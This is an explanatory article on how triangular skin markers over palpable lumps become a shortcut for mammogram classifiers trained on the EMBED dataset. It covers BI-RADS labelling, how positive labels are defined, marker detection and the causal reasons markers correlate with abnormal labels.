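# Skin markers as a shortcut in mammogram classifiers: how the association with breast cancer arises, how to test for it, and what it means for clinical use

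## Mammograms, skin markers and image classifiers

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Before taking one, staff sometimes tape a small skin marker to the breast to show where something on or under the skin lies. The marker is radio-opaque, meaning that it blocks X-rays and so appears white in the image. By a common convention, a triangle marks a lump that the woman or her doctor can feel, and a circle marks a mole. The markers help radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, but they can mislead image classifiers, programs that learn from labelled mammograms to score new ones for abnormality. In EMBED, a large public dataset from Emory University, triangles are much more common on images labelled abnormal than on normal ones.

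Suppose two women have breasts that look much alike on the X-ray. One told the radiographer, who takes the images, about a lump, and her image shows a triangular marker. The other woman's image has no marker. A classifier gives the marked image a score of 0.7 and the unmarked one 0.4. The higher score may be due to the triangle or to a faint mass beneath it, which could be the lump she felt.

Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024), in *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography*, found this pattern across a whole test set. Their classifier, trained on EMBED, systematically classified images with triangle markers as positive. This result shows that scores are associated with markers, but it doesn't establish whether the marker itself causes the score, because the women with triangle markers also have lumps. Judging such a classifier therefore requires separate evidence for three claims: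 that markers are associated with labels, that scores are associated with markers, and that the marker causes the score.

### Screening exams, diagnostic exams and biopsy

A screening exam is a routine mammogram of a woman without known symptoms. It consists of four images, two of each breast, according to *Mammography*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations on what to tell women about the test (Sardanelli, Fallenberg and colleagues, 2016). The craniocaudal (CC) view is taken from above, and the mediolateral oblique (MLO) view is taken at a slant from the side. Two angles help because tissue that overlaps in one view may separate in the other. Over 90 to 95% of screened women get a negative result. The rest return for further tests, and fewer than one in ten of them have cancer.

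A diagnostic exam investigates a symptom or an earlier abnormal finding. It starts with the same two views and adds others as needed. The most relevant here is spot compression, in which a small paddle presses on one suspicious area and spreads the tissue. AuntMinnie's *Interpretation errors* explains that a round mass can look smooth-edged on the standard views and show indistinct margins only with spot compression. Such margins warrant a biopsy.

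According to a teaching video from MRI Online, when a woman of 30 or older has a lump, staff usually place a triangular marker over the spot she feels and take CC and MLO views of both breasts. If the mammogram is two-dimensional, they add spot compression over the lump. An ultrasound follows. The triangle therefore tends to appear on diagnostic exams, which contain far more cancer than screening exams. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) found cancer in 10.2% of diagnostic exams and 0.9% of screening exams at Washington University in St. Louis (*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*).

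However, some women come to a screening appointment with a lump and mention it only when they arrive. Sardanelli and colleagues urge them to tell the radiographer, who passes the information on to the radiologists. A triangle can therefore appear on an exam that the hospital's records list as screening.

Radiologists record their conclusions on a standard scale, BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). Category 0 means that the woman needs more imaging. Category 1 is negative, 2 is benign, and 3 is probably benign, with less than a 2% chance of cancer. Category 4 is suspicious, with a chance of cancer from 2% to just under 95%, and radiologists can subdivide it into 4A, 4B and 4C. Category 5 means a chance of 95% or more, and 6 is for a cancer that a biopsy has already proven. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Understanding your mammogram report* says that screening exams receive only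 0, 1 or 2, while diagnostic exams can receive anything from 1 to 6. Under that scheme, a worrying finding on a screening image gets a 0, and a 4 or a 5 comes from the later diagnostic visit, where triangular skin markers and small compression paddles are routine.

The usual recommendation for BI-RADS categories 4 and 5 is a needle biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue and a pathologist examines it. Developers can train a classifier on either the BI-RADS category, which is a radiologist's opinion of the image, or the biopsy result, which describes the tissue. These two kinds of label do not select the same set of images.

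### What the markers are and what they mean

Skin markers are one kind of artefact, which here means anything visible in the image that is not breast tissue, including implants, pacemakers and compression paddles. Most markers today are disposable stickers. One product notice in Imaging Technology News lists lead-free triangles of 10 mm, circles of 12 mm, dots of 1.5 to 2.5 mm, and lines, each in a radio-opaque ink or in a fainter one that does not hide the tissue underneath. Older markers were often metal pellets, called "BBs".

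Marker brightness also varies with the type of scan. In tomosynthesis, the X-ray source moves in an arc and a computer reconstructs the breast as a stack of slices. Dense markers leave a trail of ghost images through that stack, which radiologists call the slinky effect. According to another Imaging Technology News article, which promotes the manufacturer Beekley Medical's products, some facilities gave up skin markers for this reason, and Beekley brought out less dense ones in 2014. Triangular markers can therefore look quite different across hospitals and years.

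Radiologists want skin markers because a mammogram flattens the breast and its skin into one image, where harmless features can look like disease. Peart (2019), a radiographer who writes mammography textbooks, notes that a mole can appear to be inside the breast tissue, where it may imitate or hide disease, and that a nipple that is not in profile can look like a lesion. Markers identify these features. Scarring can also pucker the skin and distort the tissue in ways that resemble a tumour, so a line marker along the scar shows the radiologist where the patient has had surgery.

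The lump marker, by contrast, directs attention to a place where something may be wrong. Peart advises staff to mark any lump that a patient reports, whether or not they can feel it themselves, so a triangle doesn't guarantee that a mass exists. Most lumps are benign, but the Expert Panel on Breast Imaging states in *ACR Appropriateness Criteria® Palpable Breast Masses* (2022) that a palpable mass is the most common symptom associated with breast cancer. The triangle therefore provides information about risk, whereas a circle over a mole gives no comparable reason for suspicion.

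As for who does the marking, Schueppert and colleagues attribute it to radiologists, but the clinical sources mostly describe a radiographer who follows the facility's protocol. Those protocols differ. Two trade surveys of breast imaging facilities, fourteen years apart, asked which shape each facility used:

| What staff mark | Usual shape | Facilities using it, 2003 | Facilities using it, 2017 |
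|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical scar | Line | 91% | 97% |
| Nipple | Pellet | 88.4% | 93% |
| Mole or other raised skin lesion | Circle | 76.1% | 93% |
| Palpable lump | Triangle | 33% | 67% |

The 2003 figures come from a Beekley survey that the radiologist Richard Chesbrough cites in *Mammographic markers may lead to confusion and liability* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2005), and the 2017 figures come from Peart. Market surveys are a rough guide, but the ranking is the same in both years, with the triangle last. In 2003 the triangle was not the leading choice for lumps, since 58% of facilities used a pellet and 8.1% a circle. In 2017 a triangle did not always mean a lump, because 41% of facilities also put one on a vaguer "area of concern", for which the suggested shape is a square.

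Chesbrough describes a radiologist who misread a skin marker because her previous practice had used it differently. A 57-year-old woman came for a routine mammogram and mentioned that she had felt something new, so the technologist taped a BB over the spot. The radiologist who read the images the next day had recently joined from a practice where a BB meant a mole, and she reported a negative mammogram with a skin lesion. Seven months later the woman saw another doctor about a larger mass, which proved to be an invasive cancer. A classifier trained on one hospital's markers could make the same error at another hospital, and it would not have the patient's intake form to check.

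Professional bodies recommend consistent marking but have not standardized the shapes. Since 2019, the American College of Radiology has recommended that each facility require "consistent use of radiographically distinct markers" for palpable areas, skin lesions and scars, as quoted by Imaging Technology News. Its use case for developers of marker-detection software describes a pellet for the nipple, a circle for a mole and a line for a scar. It omits the triangle, which fits its focus on potentially benign findings on screening exams, but a detector built to that description would miss the one shape strongly linked to abnormal labels. In Europe, Sardanelli and colleagues let radiologists decide whether to mark a lump, so an image without a triangle may still show a breast with a palpable lump.

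### From image to score to decision

A digital mammogram is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. Schueppert and colleagues and Tsue and colleagues both use convolutional networks to classify these images. A convolutional network slides small filters across the grid, and each filter produces a large value wherever the pixels match its pattern, such as an edge or a bright spot. Later layers combine these values into larger patterns, and the last layer takes a weighted sum and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. The network has no built-in way to distinguish tissue from a skin marker. It applies the same filters to the sharp white sides of a triangular skin marker as to the edge of a tumour, and whether those sides affect the score depends on the weights learned in training.

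An exam has several images, so developers also need a rule for combining their scores. Tsue and colleagues average the image scores for each breast and use the higher average as the exam score. A marker that inflates the score of one breast can therefore determine the woman's result.

A score becomes a decision once somebody chooses a threshold and treats every image at or above it as positive. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 images:

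| | Score at or above threshold | Score below threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Negative images | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the classifier gets right at that threshold, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the same share for negative cases, here 810 of 900, or 90%. With a lower threshold, the classifier would catch some of the 20 missed images but also raise more false alarms. Schueppert and colleagues chose the threshold at which sensitivity and specificity were equal over their whole test set, then applied it to every image.

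A classifier can have good overall figures and still perform badly on a subgroup, meaning the images that share some attribute. Suppose that 30 of the 900 negative images carry a triangle, and that 27 of those 30 score above the threshold. Specificity among marked images is then 3 in 30, or 10%, while overall specificity remains 90%.

When researchers want a measure that does not depend on one threshold, they usually use the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two positive images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative images score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive image scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against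 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

### Shortcuts, and a different kind of marker

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model is meant to detect. It may not predict the label in other data.

The five images above show how a shortcut can raise the AUC. If the positive image at 0.4 carries a triangle, and the classifier has learned to add 0.3 for one, the image scores 0.7 and ranks above all three negative images. The AUC rises from 0.83 to a perfect 1, although the classifier has become no better at assessing tissue. In a hospital that marks lumps with pellets, the classifier adds nothing and the AUC falls back to 0.83. It can fall even lower if neither positive image has a triangle but the negative image at 0.3 has one because the woman felt a harmless cyst. That negative image then scores 0.6, the positive image at 0.4 ranks below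 two of the three negative images, and the AUC drops to 4/6, or 0.67.

Skin markers are easy to confuse with view markers, which are text in the image that names the side and the projection, such as "L" and "MLO". US regulations require this text near the armpit side of the breast, according to *FDA warns about full field digital mammography units*, a notice about machines that sometimes failed to display it there. View markers don't indicate lumps or moles, but a classifier can use them as a shortcut too. Tsue and colleagues trained a model on images from which they had removed all breast tissue, leaving only the view markers. On the exams from St. Louis, it reached an AUC of 0.691, well above chance. Cancer prevalence there was 2.6% among images without view markers and 1.2% among images with them, so missing text predicted cancer. On British exams, where prevalence differed only slightly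 between the two groups, the same model's AUC was only 0.542.

To fix this, they erased every marking outside the breast before training. This does not remove skin markers, which lie over the breast.

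## What counts as a positive image in EMBED

A classifier learns whatever separates the images labelled positive from the rest. How well a triangular skin marker predicts the label therefore depends on which images the developer counted as positive, and researchers using EMBED have defined positive very differently.

### The dataset

EMBED contains 3.4 million images from about 116,000 women. In *EMory BrEast imaging Dataset (EMBED)* (2023), Jeong, Vey and colleagues describe gathering the images from two community hospitals, one inner-city hospital and one private academic hospital. They included women aged 18 or older who had a screening or diagnostic mammogram between 2013 and 2020. They wanted a racially diverse dataset that would reduce bias in classifiers, and Black and white women are equally represented.

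EMBED contains 2D mammograms, tomosynthesis scans, and C-view images, which are 2D images computed from tomosynthesis scans. Radiologists circled lesions on saved screenshots while reading the exams, and Jeong and colleagues mapped those circles back to the original images. The registry entry for the public part, AWS's *EMory BrEast Imaging Dataset (EMBED)*, lists a total of 60,000 annotated lesions, linked to descriptions of their appearance and to pathology results. Few of the annotations are on diagnostic images.

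The public part of EMBED contains 20% of the 2D and C-view images and no tomosynthesis scans. *EMBED Open Data*, the documentation from Emory HITI, the university lab that released the dataset, lists 480,323 images from 76,373 exams of 22,382 patients. Screening exams make up 72% and diagnostic exams 28%. Users must agree not to release or commercialize any model they train on the data, according to Emory's FAQ, *What are the terms of use for EMBED Open Data?*

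### From a visit to a label

According to rounded figures from Emory HITI, about 10% of screening exams receive BI-RADS 0, and those women return for a diagnostic exam. A third of the diagnostic exams end in BI-RADS 4 or 5 and a biopsy, and a third of the biopsies find cancer. Out of 1,000 screened women, about 100 return for more images, 33 have a biopsy and 11 have cancer. Women with a lump or another symptom skip screening and enter the dataset at a diagnostic exam.

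The radiologist records the BI-RADS category, side and description of each finding while reading the exam. If the woman later has a biopsy or surgery, an administrator types the pathology result into the row for the finding that led to the procedure. The most severe diagnosis in the specimen determines a code from 0 to 6: 0 for invasive cancer, 1 for non-invasive cancer, 2 for a high-risk lesion, 3 for a borderline lesion, 4 for a benign result, 5 for normal breast tissue and 6 for another kind of cancer.

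All of this goes into a clinical table with one row per finding. A separate table has one row per image, with the side and view but no diagnosis. To label an image, a user has to join the two tables by patient, exam and side. A finding in the left breast then applies to every image of that breast in the exam. A finding recorded for both breasts, or with no side, applies to every image in the exam.

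Take an invented patient. A radiologist sees a mass in her left breast on a screening exam in March. In April she has a diagnostic exam of that breast, followed by a biopsy that finds invasive cancer. Her images should end up with these entries:

| Images | BI-RADS | Pathology code |
|---|---|---|
| March, left breast, CC and MLO | 0 | 0 (invasive cancer) |
| March, right breast, CC and MLO | 1 | None |
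| April, left breast, all views | 4 | 0 (invasive cancer) |

### Where errors enter

The pathology code in the first row is the least reliable. The administrator is supposed to enter the result for both the screening and diagnostic exams, but sometimes enters it only for the diagnostic exam. The March images of a real cancer then have no cancer label. Emory HITI suggests listing each patient's pathology results by date and assigning them to earlier exams within a chosen number of days. Without this correction, cancer labels appear mainly on diagnostic images, which are also the most likely to show a triangle, so triangles can look more predictive of cancer than they are.

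Other results are missing from the dataset because the woman had her biopsy at another institution. Jeong and colleagues list this as a known gap, along with possible mistakes in the typed results. *Emory Breast Imaging Dataset EMBED* (Isaac, 2025) describes a second version, which has 260,815 patients and exams up to 2024, with outcomes checked against Georgia's cancer registry. In this version, only 32.8% of patients have five years of follow-up.

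Short follow-up makes negative labels unreliable too. *Explicitly Aligned Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction from Variable-Length Screening Histories* (2026) counts women as negative if they have no cancer diagnosis during follow-up, which it gives as eight years for EMBED. But the whole collection spans eight years, so a woman who first came in 2019 has at most two years of follow-up. *CSV File Format*, the instructions for a code repository on cancer risk, includes a sample patient who is listed as cancer-free but has zero years of follow-up after her last exam in 2015.

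Users can also label the wrong breast. If they join the tables by exam but not by side, the invented patient's healthy right breast gets the cancer label from her left breast. Emory HITI warns about this mistake, but its documentation is inconsistent about whether the BI-RADS category applies to the whole exam or to each finding. The field list describes a single category for the exam, repeated in every row. Elsewhere, the documentation describes one category per finding and gives an example in which the left breast has a 0 and the right breast a 1. Users can check which is true by looking for exams whose rows have different categories.

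Even when the side is matched correctly, every view of a breast gets the same label, so a mass visible in only one view makes both views positive. The radiologists' circles could narrow the label to one spot, but Jeong and colleagues classify about 20% of the lesions as ambiguous because, when a breast had several findings, they could not automatically tell which circle belonged to which finding.

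### Different positive classes from the same images

Schueppert and colleagues labelled images by BI-RADS category. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, needed cancer labels to study how a classifier and a radiologist might share the work of screening. *MammoSeek* (2026) presents a program that zooms in on parts of a mammogram and writes a report, and *The Impact of Longitudinal Mammogram Alignment on Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (2025) concerns the prediction of future cancer. All four use EMBED, but a positive case is something different in each:

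| Source | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Schueppert and colleagues | Image with BI-RADS above 1, or with pathology confirming cancer | Image with BI-RADS 1 |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | Cancer on biopsy within 180 days of the patient's first screening exam | Negative screening result within 500 days of follow-up |
| *MammoSeek* | Breast with cancer confirmed on the same side within 365 days | Breast with BI-RADS 1 or 2 and at least 300 days of follow-up |
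| *The Impact of Longitudinal Mammogram Alignment on Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* | BI-RADS 6, or pathology code 0 or 1 | BI-RADS 1 or 2, or BI-RADS 0 later changed to 1 or 2 |

The class that Schueppert and colleagues call non-negative is by far the broadest. It has 97,042 of their 398,458 images, or 24%. Most of these images do not show cancer, and most did not even make a radiologist suspicious. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) gives the number of public EMBED images in each BI-RADS category:

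| BI-RADS | Images |
|---|---|
| 0 (more imaging needed) | 60,576 |
| 1 (negative) | 306,708 |
| 2 (benign) | 75,377 |
| 3 (probably benign) | 24,824 |
| 4 (suspicious) | 10,419 |
| 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) | 999 |

About two-thirds of the images in categories 2 to 5 are in category 2, and only 10% are in category 4 or 5. A classifier trained on this label mostly learns to predict whether a radiologist reported any finding, including one they considered harmless.

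Cancer is much rarer. Emory's own lab and the company Lunit tested a commercial classifier on 163,449 EMBED screening exams, of which 1,368 (0.8%) had a screen-detected cancer (*Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, 2025). *Mammo-AGE*, which estimates breast age from mammograms, found that 553 of 58,983 exams (0.9%) in the public part of EMBED had a cancer diagnosis within one year.

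A triangle should be a better guide to the non-negative label than to cancer. Suppose the invented patient had felt the lump herself, staff had put a triangle over it in April, and the biopsy had found it to be benign. Her April images would still be non-negative, because the radiologist gave them a BI-RADS 4 before the biopsy, but they would not be positive under a cancer label. A classifier that raised its score because of the triangle would therefore be right only under the non-negative label. Cases like hers are common, since most lumps are benign.

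Mastrianni and colleagues excluded most women with symptoms by using each patient's first screening exam and discarding anyone who had only diagnostic exams. They reasoned that women with symptoms usually bypass screening. A biopsy within 180 days suggests that the cancer was already present when the image was taken, so a classifier trained on this label learns to find existing cancers in women who mostly have no symptoms. The 500-day limit allows for women who return late for an annual exam. It also makes cancer appear more common, because it removes healthy women who never returned but keeps women with a confirmed cancer.

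Mastrianni and colleagues' final dataset has 91,809 images from 8,126 patients, "681 of which have confirmed cancerous pathology". If the 681 are patients, 8.4% had cancer, roughly ten times the rate among EMBED's screening exams. The number makes more sense as a count of images. The researchers put about a quarter of the images into a test set and then discarded only non-cancerous ones. A quarter of 681 patients, with at least two views of each affected breast, would have given at least 340 or so cancerous test images, but there are 119. If the 681 are images, they make up 0.7% of the total, which is close to the rates in the other studies. Comparing cancer rates across EMBED studies therefore requires checking whether each one counts patients, exams, breasts or images.

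*MammoSeek* has the most careful rule about sides, since a cancer in one breast does not make the other breast positive. Its 365-day window is twice as long, so some of its positive images may come from before the tumour was visible. Its test set has 111 exams with cancer, 111 with a benign biopsy and 222 negative ones, but it calculates the AUC from only the cancer and negative exams. This leaves out women whose harmless lumps looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, so the AUC would not include many of the false alarms made by a classifier that relied on triangles.

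In risk prediction, a positive image may show no tumour. *The Impact of Longitudinal Mammogram Alignment on Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* uses only earlier screening mammograms that radiologists had read as negative, and labels each with the number of years until diagnosis. *CSV File Format* gives the same rules for EMBED and includes a sample patient who was diagnosed in 2020. Her images from 2016 are labelled as four years from cancer and those from 2017 as three, in every view of both breasts. These labels are reasonable for predicting whether a woman will develop cancer, but they would be poor labels for a classifier meant to find a tumour in a particular breast.

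Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-FM*, trained a general-purpose mammography model by matching images to text instead of category labels. EMBED gave them structured findings rather than written reports, so they inserted the findings into sentence templates prepared by a radiologist, for example to describe a mass, its shape and its position. The model learns from these sentences what radiologists call a mass, and Ghosh and colleagues apply it to cancer diagnosis only later. They restricted the training data to 2D screening mammograms, and all 20,381 of their EMBED patients have BI-RADS 0, 1 or 2. Excluding the diagnostic exams should also remove most, but not all, of the triangular skin markers.

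### The missing BI-RADS 0 images

Schueppert and colleagues count an image as normal only if its BI-RADS category is 1, and as non-negative if its category is above 1 or it has a confirmed cancer. A BI-RADS 0 image without a confirmed cancer fits neither definition. Yet their 301,416 normal images and 97,042 non-negative images add up to 398,458, the total they give for the dataset.

Neither their paper nor the README for their released code, *mammo artifacts*, explains what happened to the rest of the BI-RADS 0 images. The README mentions a file that defines the datasets, where such a rule would normally be, but does not state the rule. The question remains open, although the counts by category narrow down the possible answers.

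The public release has 81,865 more images than Schueppert and colleagues report, so they must have left some out or used a different version. They could plausibly have dropped the BI-RADS 0 images, which would account for about three-quarters of the difference. They could also plausibly have counted them as normal, in which case they removed 18% of the normal class and 13% of the non-negative class for other reasons. If they had counted them all as non-negative, that class would have started with about 172,000 images, and it is hard to explain why they would then have removed 44% of it but only 2% of the normal images.

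Both would make a classifier more likely to use triangles, because a suspicious mass gets a 0 at screening and a 4 or 5 only at the diagnostic exam. If Schueppert and colleagues counted the screening images as normal, the training data would contain similar masses with opposite labels, and a triangle would be one of the few visible differences between them. If they dropped those images, the suspicious masses in the training data would come almost entirely from diagnostic exams, where triangles are common. Counting BI-RADS 0 as positive would have added many abnormal images without triangles and so weakened the association.

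BI-RADS 0 images, which have no clear class in the other study, are the only source of positives in a public competition by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), whose data come partly from EMBED. A breast is positive in that competition if a screening exam received BI-RADS 0 and pathology then proved cancer, as Trivedi, Vazirabad and colleagues explain in *Open-Source Dataset for the RSNA Screening Mammography Cancer Detection Challenge*.

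### What the tables leave out

EMBED's original tables have no fields for skin markers, implants or pacemakers. To find the images that show a triangle, a user has to look through them or train a program to do so, and Schueppert and colleagues did both.

The `spot_mag` field should be 1 for spot compression and magnification views and 0 for standard ones. Schueppert and colleagues found that it misses many such images, as their own detector identified 756 more images with compression than the field did. They excluded spot compression views before training their cancer classifier, but a developer who relied on `spot_mag` alone to do this would leave some images with paddles in the training data. A paddle is as clear a sign of a diagnostic exam as a triangle is.

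Restricting the data to screening exams is not entirely reliable either. Emory HITI warns that the exam type in the image table occasionally differs from the one in the clinical table because of data entry errors, and advises users to inspect the images from those exams or discard them.

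## Counting how often markers go with positive labels

Checking whether markers are associated with labels requires only a count of how many normal images and how many non-negative images show a triangle, not a classifier. Tsue and colleagues list this comparison first among their four checks for a shortcut, though they use cancer as the label. Because EMBED's tables do not record skin markers, Schueppert and colleagues had to find the markers before counting them.

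### Finding the markers

They first labelled 22,012 images by hand, recording whether each showed a circle marker, a triangle marker, a breast implant, a support device such as a pacemaker, or the hardware used for spot compression and magnification. They chose the first images at random and the rest by active learning, using a partly trained model's predictions to look for more examples of each artefact and for hard negatives, which are images that lack the artefact but are easy to mistake for ones that have it.

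This saves a great deal of work when an artefact is rare. By their later estimate, a random 1,000 images would include only about 28 with a triangle. But it also means that the hand-labelled images do not represent the dataset:

| Artefact | Share of hand-labelled images | Estimated share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Circle marker | 22.3% | 9.7% |
| Triangle marker | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Implant | 8.2% | 2.8% |
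| Support device | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Spot compression | 5.7% | 8.6% |

Quoting the hand-labelled shares as rates for EMBED would overstate the frequency of both kinds of skin marker about twofold and understate that of spot compression. Schueppert and colleagues do not report the size of the random subset, so readers cannot correct the shares from the published figures.

The hand labels were for training a detector that could label the remaining images. The detector is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. It uses the same layers for all five artefacts but has a separate yes-or-no output for each, so it can give one image several tags, such as a triangle and spot compression.

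Schueppert and colleagues report splitting the labelled images into 65% for training, 15% for validation and 25% for testing, which adds up to 105%. The training share was probably 60%. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same university on editing markers out of mammograms, lists 13,207, 3,300 and 5,503 images for the three sets, which is a split of 60%, 15% and 25%.

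On the test images, the detector's mean AUC was .993, and its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was above 98% for every artefact. Image size matters because a marker is only about a centimetre wide and covers very few pixels in a small image. When Rasal and colleagues adapted the detector to images of 192 by 192 pixels, the AUC was .91.

### The counts

Schueppert and colleagues then ran the detector on EMBED and compared its tags with the labels for all 398,458 images. The first two columns of numbers below are theirs, and the other two follow from them by division:

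| Detector's tag | Normal images | Non-negative images | Share non-negative | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle marker | 3,769 | 7,477 | 66.5% | 6.2 |
| Circle marker | 31,698 | 7,148 | 18.4% | 0.70 |
| Spot compression | 6,734 | 27,370 | 80.3% | 12.6 |
| Implant | 8,973 | 2,111 | 19.0% | 0.73 |
| Support device | 775 | 309 | 28.5% | 1.2 |
| No artefact | 251,805 | 57,699 | 18.6% | 0.71 |
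| All images | 301,416 | 97,042 | 24.4% | 1 |

Of the 11,246 images with a triangle, 7,477 (66.5%) are non-negative, compared with 24.4% of the whole dataset. Of the 38,846 images with a circle, only 18.4% are non-negative, so under this label, images with a circle are slightly more likely than average to be normal.

The likelihood ratio is a marker's frequency among positive images divided by its frequency among negative ones. It measures the same association, but doesn't depend on how many positive images a dataset has. Triangles appear on 7,477 of 97,042 non-negative images (7.7%) and 3,769 of 301,416 normal ones (1.25%), a ratio of about 6.2. Circles appear on 7.4% and 10.5% of these groups, respectively, a ratio of 0.70. A ratio above 1 means the marker is more common on positive images, below 1 means it is less common, and exactly 1 means it carries no information about the label.

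Multiplying the ratio by the odds before considering markers gives the odds for a marked image, which can be converted to a probability. In EMBED, the initial odds that an image is non-negative are 97,042 to 301,416, or 0.32. A triangle raises them to 0.32 × 6.2, or about 2, meaning two non-negative images for each normal one, which is the 66.5% in the table. If a hospital used triangles exactly as Emory does but only 5% of its images were non-negative, a triangle would raise the odds from 1 to 19 to about 0.32, and only 24% of the marked images would be non-negative. The 66.5% is therefore specific to EMBED's mix of images. The ratio of 6.2 could apply elsewhere, but only if staff mark lumps equally often and with the same shape, which is doubtful given the surveys of marking practice.

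A rare marker can improve overall performance only slightly, even if it is strongly associated with positive labels. A rule that called an image positive whenever it had a triangle would catch 7.7% of the non-negative images and correctly call 98.75% of the normal ones negative. Its AUC would be 0.53, barely better than guessing. The same rule applied to spot compression would reach 0.63. A classifier's overall AUC could therefore be respectable with or without the triangles, and a developer would learn almost nothing from it about whether the classifier uses them.

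Schueppert and colleagues write that nearly all images with spot compression have a non-negative result, but their counts put it at 80%, with 6,734 normal images. The number of normal images is not so surprising because, according to Emory HITI, the finding disappears or proves benign in about two-thirds of diagnostic exams, and the woman gets a BI-RADS 1 or 2.

All these counts are based on the detector's predictions, and even with a balanced accuracy of 98%, many detections of a rare artefact can be false. If the detector had wrongly tagged 2% of the images without a triangle, almost 8,000 of the 11,246 triangles it reported would have been false. Its error rate on normal images must have been lower than 2%, since it tagged only 1.25% of them. The test set was also probably harder than the rest of EMBED, because active learning had filled it with confusing images.

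Random false tags would make the association look weaker than it is, because only about 24% of them would be on non-negative images. False tags would exaggerate the association only if the detector produced them more often on non-negative images, for example by mistaking part of a compression paddle for a marker. Schueppert and colleagues do not break down the detector's errors by label, but a developer could check a few hundred tagged images in each class by eye.

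### Why triangles go with abnormal labels

A sticker on the skin cannot make the tissue beneath it abnormal, so the association must have another source. A causal graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, shows what that source is:

```
cancer, cyst or other cause ──> lump ──> triangle marker
            │                    │
            │                    └──> diagnostic exam ──> spot compression
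            │
            └──> visible finding ──> non-negative label
```

When a woman has a lump she can feel, staff tape a triangular marker over it, and she usually goes straight to a diagnostic exam. Whatever caused the lump may also be visible on the X-ray. If it is, the radiologist reports it and the image is labeled non-negative. The marker and the label go together because both can result from the same mass. Adding or removing the marker would not change whether the breast contains a mass.

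The graph also implies that the triangle adds little information about disease once the lump is known. Among women with lumps, those at hospitals that use triangles should be no more likely to have cancer than those at hospitals that use pellets, if the hospitals see similar patients. A classifier given only the image has no record of the lump, so the triangle gives it new information.

The triangle may also influence the label. Radiologists see the marker too, and may look harder at that spot and report something they would otherwise not have mentioned. Because the non-negative label depends mainly on the radiologist's BI-RADS category, the marker could cause some of the positive labels even though it doesn't cause cancer. Researchers can't separate this effect from the lump's effect using the counts. To measure it, they would have to show radiologists the same images with and without the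 marker.

Rasal and colleagues use a simpler graph, in which markers and cancer are separate causes of the image with no link between them. That may be enough for a program that erases a marker without changing the tissue. But the graph leaves out the lump, so it does not explain why markers and cancer occur together.

The increased risk of cancer in women with a lump is well documented. In *Racial and Ethnic Variation in Diagnostic Mammography Performance*, Nyante, Abraham and colleagues (2023) studied 51,014 diagnostic mammograms of women who reported a lump. The mammograms were taken between 2005 and 2018 at facilities in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a US network that links mammograms to cancer registries. Of these exams, 3,688 (72 per 1,000) were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year.

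*National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Lee, Abraham and colleagues, 2023) reports that 14,230 of 2,301,766 screening exams at BCSC facilities from 2011 to 2018 were followed by cancer within a year, or about 6 per 1,000. Radiologists detected 5.8 cancers per 1,000 exams with tomosynthesis and 5.3 with 2D mammography. Women with lumps were therefore about twelve times as likely to have cancer as women at a routine screening, although they were on average about ten years younger.

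The difference is not only between diagnostic and screening exams. BCSC's *Cancers by Indication for Examination for 401,548 Diagnostic Mammography Examinations*, which covers 2007 to 2013, gives the cancer rate for each reason for a diagnostic exam:

| Reason for the diagnostic exam | Cancers per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|
| Palpable lump | 64.5 |
| Abnormal screening exam | 45.8 |
| Breast problem with no lump, or lump unknown | 24.9 |
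| Short-interval follow-up | 10.2 |

A triangle is therefore more informative than knowing only that an exam is diagnostic, because it usually indicates the reason with the highest rate. A compression paddle may appear on an exam done for any of these reasons.

Newer studies found risks in the same range. Van Ieperen, van de Laar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood of breast cancer among women presenting with breast-related symptoms*, followed women aged 30 or older who saw their general practitioner in a Dutch network of seven practices. Of 993 episodes that involved a lump, 89 (9.0%) turned out to be cancer. They also cite a rate of 5.4% among women referred to an imaging centre for a lump. In *Fatty Breasts and Palpable Lumps* by Nwamuo, Lin and colleagues (2026), 86 of 1,552 women (6%) had a cancer that corresponded to their lump. That study included only women whose breasts are almost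 entirely fat, where a mass is easiest to see.

In all of these groups, more than nine in ten lumps were not cancer. Many lumps do not show up on the X-ray. Nwamuo and colleagues found nothing on the mammogram that matched the lump in 1,139 of their 1,552 women, and only one of those 1,139 had cancer. In most of the 3,769 normal EMBED images with a triangle, the woman probably felt a lump, staff marked it, and the radiologist saw nothing abnormal. These images matter most for judging a classifier, because one that treats the triangle as a sign of a positive label would get them wrong.

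### Why circles lean towards normal

Circle markers, which indicate moles, have a likelihood ratio of 0.70 in large part because of the comparison group, not because moles protect against breast disease. Images with a circle are non-negative 18.4% of the time, almost the same as the 18.6% for images with no artefact. The average for the whole dataset is higher, at 24.4%, largely because it includes 34,104 spot compression images, most of them non-negative. Without those, it falls to 19.1%.

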